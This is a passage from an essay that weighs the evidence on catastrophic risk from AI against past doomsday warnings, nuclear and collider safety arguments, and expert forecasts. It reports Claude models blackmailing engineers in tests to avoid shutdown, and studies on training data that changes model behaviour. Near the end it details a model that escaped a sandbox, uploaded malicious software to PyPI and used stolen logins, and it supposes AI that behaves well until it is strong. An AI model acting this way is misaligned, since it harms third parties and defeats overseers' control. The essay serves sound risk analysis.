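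In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. President Bill Clinton read it, asked officials how realistic it was, and in 1998 asked Congress for more money to defend against biological attacks. By then, the cult Aum Shinrikyo had already released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Congress had passed a law in 1996 to train American cities to respond to such attacks. The novel may have added to Clinton's concern, but it is hard to say how much of the money Congress would have approved without it.

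### Stories in the training data of AI

*WarGames* may have made its own plot less likely, but stories about AI could make theirs more likely. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites analyses of open models that found a "massive preponderance" of fiction in the text they learn from. If a model learns from stories how an AI is supposed to behave, resemblance to science fiction would be a reason to worry more. Researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that developers did not intend. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the effect, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

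Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that in May 2026 the company blamed fiction for this behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, are more cautious, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. After they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They did not test the effect of adding or removing hostile stories.

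That result shows that training text can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that hostile stories caused the blackmail. Training on a quite different kind of text also reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, on a set of three tests that included blackmail, by training the model on conversations in which it advises users about their ethical dilemmas.

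Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more direct test on small language models that differed only in what they had read about AI. They asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. Added texts made up about 1 per cent of the training data, and they described AIs in situations like those in some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

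| Training text | Questions that the added texts covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding texts about misbehaving AIs had a small effect on the model's answers to questions the texts covered and none on its other answers. After the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained on these texts chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out technical writing along with the fiction. The added texts also mixed research papers and news articles with science fiction and film plots. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction alone, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast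 AI companion, it worked much less well than their mixture. The experiment is therefore better evidence about writing on AI in general than about stories.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of the same texts on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about misbehaving AIs, another on 230,000 about well-behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training, which might have hidden a difference. A smaller gap remained on the multiple-choice questions, but the first two copies scored about the same on most of the more realistic chat tests. When OpenAI tested the three copies as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, it found no significant difference between their average scores.

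Stories without AI in them can also change how a model behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the conversations with insults. In further experiments, models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones. Stories about a polite human saboteur might therefore influence a model more than stories about a hostile robot.

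In ordinary training, any one story is a far smaller share of the text than those 100 were. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls anything its own writers publish "a drop in the ocean", and says that if such texts turn out to matter, companies can leave them out of the training data. That would be easier for stories about rogue AIs than for stories about treacherous people, which are much more common.

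## What past false alarms show

People have wrongly predicted the end of civilisation many times, and some critics infer that the next such prediction is probably wrong too. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that have all "proven to be wrong".

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives several examples of false alarms in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, in which armies had used poison gas on a large scale, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Armies hardly used gas in that next war. Soon afterwards, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and that nobody could evade it. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international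 relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear world war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Instead, the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller thinks people then became alarmed about Japan, China, terrorism and finally AI.

Morgenthau was wrong, but the prime minister's case is less clear. The words seem to come from a November 1932 speech by Stanley Baldwin, who was between terms as prime minister. He was talking about bombing in general, and he told young men that the future was in their hands. War came seven years later and killed at least 60 million people. European civilisation survived, but anyone who had dismissed Baldwin as an alarmist would have been badly prepared for the war.

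Suppose people have given twenty warnings of this kind and none has come true. If each had an even chance of coming true, the probability of twenty failures in a row would be about one in a million. If each had a 10 per cent chance, that probability would be 12 per cent, which is not very surprising. The record is therefore strong evidence that such warnings don't usually come true, but weak evidence against each having a 10 per cent chance.

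Mueller complains that people who put the chance of extinction by AI at 10 per cent have protected themselves from being proved wrong, which Morgenthau did not do. If humanity is still here in ten years, they can say they were "90 percent right". The complaint is fair for any single forecast. If someone makes many 10 per cent forecasts, we can check whether about one in ten comes true, but we can't do this with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check after one came true.

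### Grey goo, automation and *The Limits to Growth*

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first. Drexler warned that machines able to live on natural materials might escape and consume the living world, an outcome that became known as grey goo. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy cited the danger when he called for an end to some nanotechnology research.

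Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself in the wild, and in 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing doesn't need one. A molecular factory could make products, and even parts for more factories, but it would depend on supplied materials and instructions, so it could not spread on its own. Drexler and Phoenix worried more about deliberate misuse than about an accident. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

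Drexler found that engineers could do without free-living replicators, much as the company in the bacterium example could make its product depend on a nutrient the sea lacks. He did not find that such replicators would be harmless. Still, the alarm misled people for years, because they thought progress in the field would normally lead to a machine that nobody had a good reason to build.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was more plainly wrong. In 2013 MIRI, a research institute that itself warns about AI, asked Jonah Sinick to examine past attempts to plan decades ahead. Sinick reported that Wiener expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable unless somebody took countermeasures, and to cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. In 1950 Wiener guessed that the new machines would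 take ten to twenty years to become established. American unemployment, which had reached about 25 per cent in 1933, stayed below 7 per cent every year from 1950 to 1970.

Sinick thought the forecast was naive even for its time. In his view Wiener held strong opinions, relied too much on one big idea and changed his mind little as evidence came in. That is a reason to trust Wiener's judgement less on other subjects. But the unemployment figures are not direct evidence against his 1960 warning that people might give a machine a purpose that was not quite the one they wanted, and then be unable to stop it in time.

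*The Limits to Growth* (1972) reported a computer model's projections for population, industry and natural resources. Sinick expected a failed prophecy. The book's oldest author was 31, none had credentials in long-range forecasting, and the book seemed to resemble Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Critics also complained that the authors had forgotten that people can substitute other resources for scarce ones.

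When Sinick read *The Limits to Growth*, he found that its fourth chapter discusses substitution at length. The book's central claim is that society will probably collapse by 2100 if resource use keeps growing exponentially. Sinick concluded that many critics and defenders had seriously misrepresented the book, and that none of its important predictions had turned out wrong. It is too early to count the central claim as a success, since 2100 is still 74 years away. MIRI published these findings after Sinick had studied only a few cases, and drew no firm conclusions about long-range planning in general.

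All three warnings were conditional, and it is unfair to judge them as if they weren't. But a condition can also protect a bad forecast from being proved wrong. A defender of Wiener could say that post-war spending on education was the countermeasure, and it would be hard to show otherwise. A condition should count only if the forecaster stated it beforehand and clearly enough for others to check. If it was never met, the forecast wasn't wrong, but the forecaster deserves no credit for it. Nobody can defend Wells or Morgenthau this way, since both thought nothing could be done.

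### Nobody survives to record an extinction

Orsi (2026) remarks in *So, what's the beef with AI?* that people who shrug off doomsday predictions will "be wrong exactly once". Orsi thinks extinction by AI is quite unlikely, but the point is a serious objection to treating past false alarms as evidence of safety. Anyone looking back on human history will find that humanity survived, however likely extinction was.

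*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows how this could distort an estimate. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth, each with a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption during some period. Intelligent life survives one eruption in ten. Then 500 planets have no eruption, and intelligent life survives on 50 of the others. Only 9 per cent of scientists on those 550 planets find an eruption in their geological records, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high. If no species could survive an eruption, no scientist's record would contain one, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust such a record at all.

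Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that they leave out some of the evidence, because long survival is a sign that catastrophes are rare. Suppose every eruption is fatal and the Earth has come through ten periods in which one could have happened. If the chance of an eruption were 50 per cent in each period, the probability of surviving all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. If the chance were 1 per cent, it would be about 90 per cent. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 900 to 1. Thomas imagines a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on the Earth's volcanoes. She would take the Earth's clean record as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, and an Earthling who knows the same facts should agree with her. The reply seems right, though Thomas accepts that philosophers dispute some of its assumptions.

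Humanity's record of survival helps critics much more with old dangers than with new ones. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, and from this Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. At that rate, the species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting so long. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. If they had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, humanity would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one until now, so a rate that high is unlikely. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 44 per cent, so 81 years without a catastrophe can't rule that rate out. There is no record of survival for technologies that nobody has built yet.

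### Near misses and smaller disasters

People can survive disasters short of extinction and count them. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulation of 100,000 worlds in which disasters kill between 2 and 100 per cent of the population. When the survivable disasters did no lasting damage, the average inhabitant's estimate of how often they happened was nearly right. When severe ones could also slow later growth, inhabitants put the chance of the worst survivable disasters at about half its true value. These numbers depend on the simulation's settings, but they suggest that missing observers distort estimates of risk much less for disasters short of extinction.

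Counting small disasters is most useful for estimating the risk of large ones when the same process causes both. Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones, and astronomers can study the populations of rocks that both come from. Ćirković and colleagues suggest extrapolating from small craters to large ones and comparing the result with craters on other bodies in the solar system. This is harder with technology. The OpenAI model that got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face caused a small accident, but nobody knows whether a permanent loss of control would be a larger accident of the same kind or would require abilities that the model lacked.

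Near misses are good evidence that a route to catastrophe exists, but much poorer evidence of how likely it is. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose there have been eight incidents as serious as that in 80 years. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to war, the risk was about 1 in 100 a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it was about 1 in 10,000 a year. Historians can count the incidents, but they have to guess how close each one came to war. One person may see Petrov's decision as luck, while another sees it as a safeguard that worked.

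### Warnings that people acted on

People may have prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. The ozone layer and the year 2000 computer problem are the usual examples. Suppose biologists warned about twenty engineered microbes, tests showed that four were dangerous, and the companies redesigned those four before release. None of the twenty caused a famine. A critic can predict from this record that the twenty-first will not cause one either, if the company runs the tests and acts on the results. But the critic would be wrong to tell the company to skip the tests, because one in five of the earlier microbes was dangerous before it was redesigned.

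People can abuse this argument, since anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. To support that claim, they need evidence that people changed what they were doing and that the disaster would otherwise have happened. Morgenthau can't make the claim, because he had said that the disaster could not be prevented.

Mueller himself approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial that said, "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint is part of why past predictions failed, that is some comfort, because it suggests that societies often respond in time.

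### Which past cases to count

Critics can say that no prediction of technological catastrophe has come true partly because they choose which cases to include. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming as earlier predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation, with AI as the newest. Someone who fears AI could choose another reference class, such as the arrival of a more capable rival, where the record is terrible. The LessWrong post mentions the Neanderthals, who disappeared in competition with *Homo sapiens*, and Native Americans, whose numbers fell roughly tenfold through disease when Europeans arrived.

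Neither choice is obviously correct, but a class is better if its past cases share whatever would cause the new catastrophe. Most of Mueller's examples are about war between states, which leaders had to choose and had strong reasons to avoid. An AI system that its makers could not switch off could cause a catastrophe without any leader choosing one. The Neanderthal comparison also has a weakness because, as Richards and colleagues argue in their *Noema* essay, AI does not compete with people for food and land.

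Critics can answer that even if the dangers in their cases differ, the forecasters are similar. Clever and well-informed people keep concluding that the end is near, so another such conclusion is weak evidence by itself. This is a good reason to start with a low estimate and adjust it as other evidence comes in. If the starting estimate is a 1 per cent chance that the plastic-eating bacterium is dangerous, and tank tests give a result ten times as likely for a dangerous strain as for a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 9 per cent.

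### What a fair count would need

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency, reviews 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. The cases involve health and environmental warnings, not predicted extinctions. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four as false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. The response to swine flu also caused some deaths.

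Four out of 88 is not the share of all warnings that are false, because the list was drawn from critics' complaints, not from a sample of warnings. Hansen and Tickner also counted a case only if regulators had acted, which excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, a false alarm by any ordinary standard. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier publication of the count used questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as "real". The study still shows that critics' lists of false alarms can contain many that were not false.

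The record of long-range forecasts in general is hard to use. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had checked forecasts of ten years or more, and commissioned a new one for a charitable funder. Some old forecasts were precise, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). But another, from 1964, was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say what would have counted as one. Even when a forecast is precise, the data needed to check it may no longer exist.

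Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50 per cent chance but a bad one if they gave each 90 per cent. Forecasts usually had no simple method to be compared with, such as extending the current trend, so easy ones could look skilful. Few forecasters expected anybody to check, and few studies could show which methods had made a forecast accurate. Muehlhauser adds that results from one kind of forecasting may not carry over to another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political experts avoided most of these problems, but the long-term results available in 2019 mostly covered three to five years.

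A fair count of catastrophe warnings would have to start with a sample that somebody drew without looking at the outcomes, for example every warning in certain journals over a fixed period. For each, the scorers would record the predicted event, the deadline, any condition and the stated probability. They would need separate categories for disasters that people averted and for forecasts that are still open. The warnings in this section are not such a sample, but they show why a simple "right" or "wrong" is not enough:

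| Warning | Condition | Deadline | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, 1932: war destroys European civilisation | Nations keep their bombers | The next war | War came, civilisation survived |
| Wells, 1945: the end of all life | None | "Close at hand" | Wrong |
| Wiener, 1950: unemployment worse than in the 1930s | No countermeasures | About 10 to 20 years | Wrong, unless countermeasures prevented it |
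| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: collapse of society | Growth in resource use continues | 2100 | Open |
| Morgenthau, 1979: nuclear world war | None | No exact date | Has not happened |
| Drexler, 1986: grey goo | Somebody builds free-living replicators | None | Condition not met |

Some recent warnings about AI are easier to score because they come with dates and probabilities. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. One of its writers, Scott Alexander, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker points out that the writers called 2027 their "modal (most likely) year". They meant the year in which AI was most likely to match people at almost any mental task. In the scenario, the AI does not kill people until mid-2030, so at the end of 2027 a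 scorer could check only the forecast about AI's abilities.

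## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might burn up the atmosphere. The explosion could heat the air so quickly that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, and the energy from each fusion might set off more. Nobody had ever exploded an atomic bomb, so there were no past cases to count. The physicists tried to calculate the danger rather than dismiss it for lack of data.

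A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Hot electrons give off most of the lost heat as X-rays, which pass straight out through the air. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret report in 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic version they assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction and that every reaction released as much energy as it could. Even then, the air lost heat faster than it gained it. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. A real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

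They did not need past cases of the atmosphere burning, because the danger depended on physical quantities that they could calculate or deliberately exaggerate. They still mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because no good experiments supported the argument. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, two leaders of the bomb project, had agreed in 1942 that experiments were necessary. The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945 without those experiments. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction in the 1950s, and some of them did not know why anyone wanted the data. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

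The best-known figure for this danger has a weaker basis. Compton had said that Nazi rule would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the estimate came out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that nothing in the 1946 report could produce such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theorists, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". People who distrust precise probabilities for unprecedented events are right to distrust this one, but the argument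 about heat losses doesn't depend on it.

### Particle colliders

Physicists had better evidence about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the Large Hadron Collider's entire planned programme of collisions about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun, without destroying either.

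The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates tends to fly on at high speed and might pass harmlessly through the planet, whereas a collider can create particles that move slowly enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues addressed this problem separately for microscopic black holes, the most widely feared product. They expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, yet both still exist. Uncharged ones could escape from the Earth, but not from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser and have also survived.

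The safety case for an earlier collider, RHIC at Brookhaven in New York State, was less careful. People feared that it might make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* gave theoretical reasons for ruling this out, and added that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it. According to Kent, the first version also said that upper limits on the risk, one of them about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". A second group calculated a limit of 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, and wrote that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their limit allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth within that time. The Brookhaven reviewers dropped their reassuring language after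 he complained.

Kent also stresses that an upper limit is not an estimate. Even if strangelets are impossible and the risk is zero, the Moon's survival can only show that the risk is below some figure. So nobody should quote 1 in 10,000 as the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth, or call that limit comfortable.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the Earth's age to correct for the fact that nobody survives to record an extinction. If disasters often destroyed planets, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. The paper concludes that such disasters strike a planet at most about once in a billion years, and that the risk from colliders is below one in a trillion a year.

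Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that this argument contains a "fundamental error". If the danger begins only once a planet exists, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive its first few billion years, so a planet's date of formation is no evidence about the danger. Kent seems to be right about strangelets and black holes. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover dangers that only a new technology makes possible, such as engineered microbes.

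### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction, and the correction may itself be wrong. Experts can make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. Their calculation left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15 megatons. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

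Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

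Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Multiplying those two figures gives one in a million, and adding the report's one in a billion hardly changes that. The overall chance is therefore about a thousand times what the report calculated. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument was probably flawed.

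One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. The chance of error also grows with the number of steps in an argument. The strangelet calculation that gave the limit of 1 in 50 million has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to about 0.3 per cent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause disaster. That figure assumes the physics is right, and it is far smaller than the chance that a physicist has overlooked something.

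An obvious objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. The objection is serious, because the answer depends almost entirely on that guess. The table keeps the report's one in a billion and the one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and changes only the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
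| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. They calculated that if 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that probability would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

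That seems too demanding, since people can often say something about what would happen if an argument failed. If the argument from the Moon's survival is flawed, strangelets still have to be stable, carry a negative charge, form in a collider and survive the collision before they can consume the Earth. Physicists have separate reasons to doubt several of these. Most flaws in a safety argument leave its conclusion true. Independent arguments also help, because if the theory of black hole evaporation is wrong, the survival of dense stars is still evidence of safety.

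The formula implies that critics of AI warnings cannot justify putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero. Even if they have an excellent argument that a catastrophe is impossible, its chance is still at least P(X|not A)P(not A). However, the formula does not support Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. A one in a million correction to a 10 per cent estimate makes no practical difference, and doubts about an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain would lower the estimated chance.

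People also have to act on guesses when waiting is itself a choice. *Big bang, low bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against launching. They had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide. The engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, so they had more to go on than anyone estimating the chance of extinction by AI. *Big bang, low bar* calls this a difference of degree. The difference is large, which is a good reason to give a wide range for the AI estimate, but not to put the chance at zero.

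### Long chains of steps

Richards and colleagues argue that extinction by AI would take many steps, and that people could stop it at any of them. Every extra step does make an outcome less likely, and people often underestimate by how much. Someone who thinks each of ten steps is 90 per cent likely may feel fairly sure of the outcome, but the chance that all ten happen is only 35 per cent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did the multiplication for AI. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that can plan, act on their plans and outdo people at important tasks. The percentages are those he first published, in 2021:

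| Step, by 2070 | Chance, if the steps above happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
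| This continues until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith asked readers to hold these numbers "very lightly", and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small changes in the same direction have a large combined effect. Adding 15 percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the original 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, and subtracting 15 points lowers it to about 1 per cent. The first two steps also look much more likely than they did in 2021. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the estimate would be about 10 per cent.

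The opposite mistake is to divide an event into steps until it looks impossible. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, so his overall chance came to about 2 per cent. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method put his chance at 25 per cent, but betting markets put it at 74 per cent. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, thinks Silver had not considered how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get that far. Forecasters should estimate the probability of each step as if the earlier ones had happened, but people find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list gives a lower answer whatever the subject. And they forget that an event may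 happen in a way that isn't on the list.

Silver's forecast is only one case. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky also criticised, replied that he had made each probability depend on the earlier steps, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His objection is fair, because the errors are avoidable and listing the steps at least shows people where they disagree.

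The main problem for Richards and colleagues' argument is that checkpoints may fail together. Suppose there are five, and each stops 80 per cent of dangerous AI systems. If the failures are independent, about 1 system in 3,000 gets past all five. Now suppose that one dangerous system in ten is good at looking harmless and has an 80 per cent chance of passing each checkpoint, while the others have a 13 per cent chance. Each checkpoint still stops 80 per cent of dangerous systems overall, but about 1 in 30 gets past all five. One reason to expect this, from Carlsmith, is that a system with long-term goals might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to.

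He also agrees with part of their argument. He expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which might well be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But these responses take time and could come too late if AI improved very quickly or careless companies outcompeted careful ones.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI that seeks power for itself. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that many people find this scenario implausible and wrongly dismiss the whole danger as a result. An obedient system could still help a doomsday cult design a virus. An estimate of the total risk from AI would also have to include such misuse.

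### What experts and forecasters think

These probabilities are personal judgements, so it is natural to collect many of them. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a worldwide halt, stresses that 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. That is true, but most gave less. Respondents were also told to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task.

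The answers depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, it was 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so these answers were clearly not carefully worked-out probabilities. The survey is good evidence that the worry is common among people who build AI, but not that the right number is 5 per cent rather than 1 or 15.

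The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared specialists with people who had proved unusually good at short-term forecasting. After the two groups had exchanged arguments for months, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median skilled forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 per cent for specialists in the various dangers and 1 per cent for the forecasters.

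Both sides may have been biased. People who already fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its dangers, and the forecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. Knowledge of a related subject can also mislead. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

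In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, scored the forecasts that could be checked by then. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, especially the skilled forecasters. The skilled forecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 per cent. An AI did so in July 2025. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did best on near-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about extinction from the others. The scores are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the skilled forecasters did, but they are little help in judging whether people could control it.

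### AI models that entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by hacking a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

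In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free disposable address and used it to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

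Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) had treated the cases known by then as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and that the company had been wrong in July to rely on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Anthropic has published the record of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can check this conclusion.

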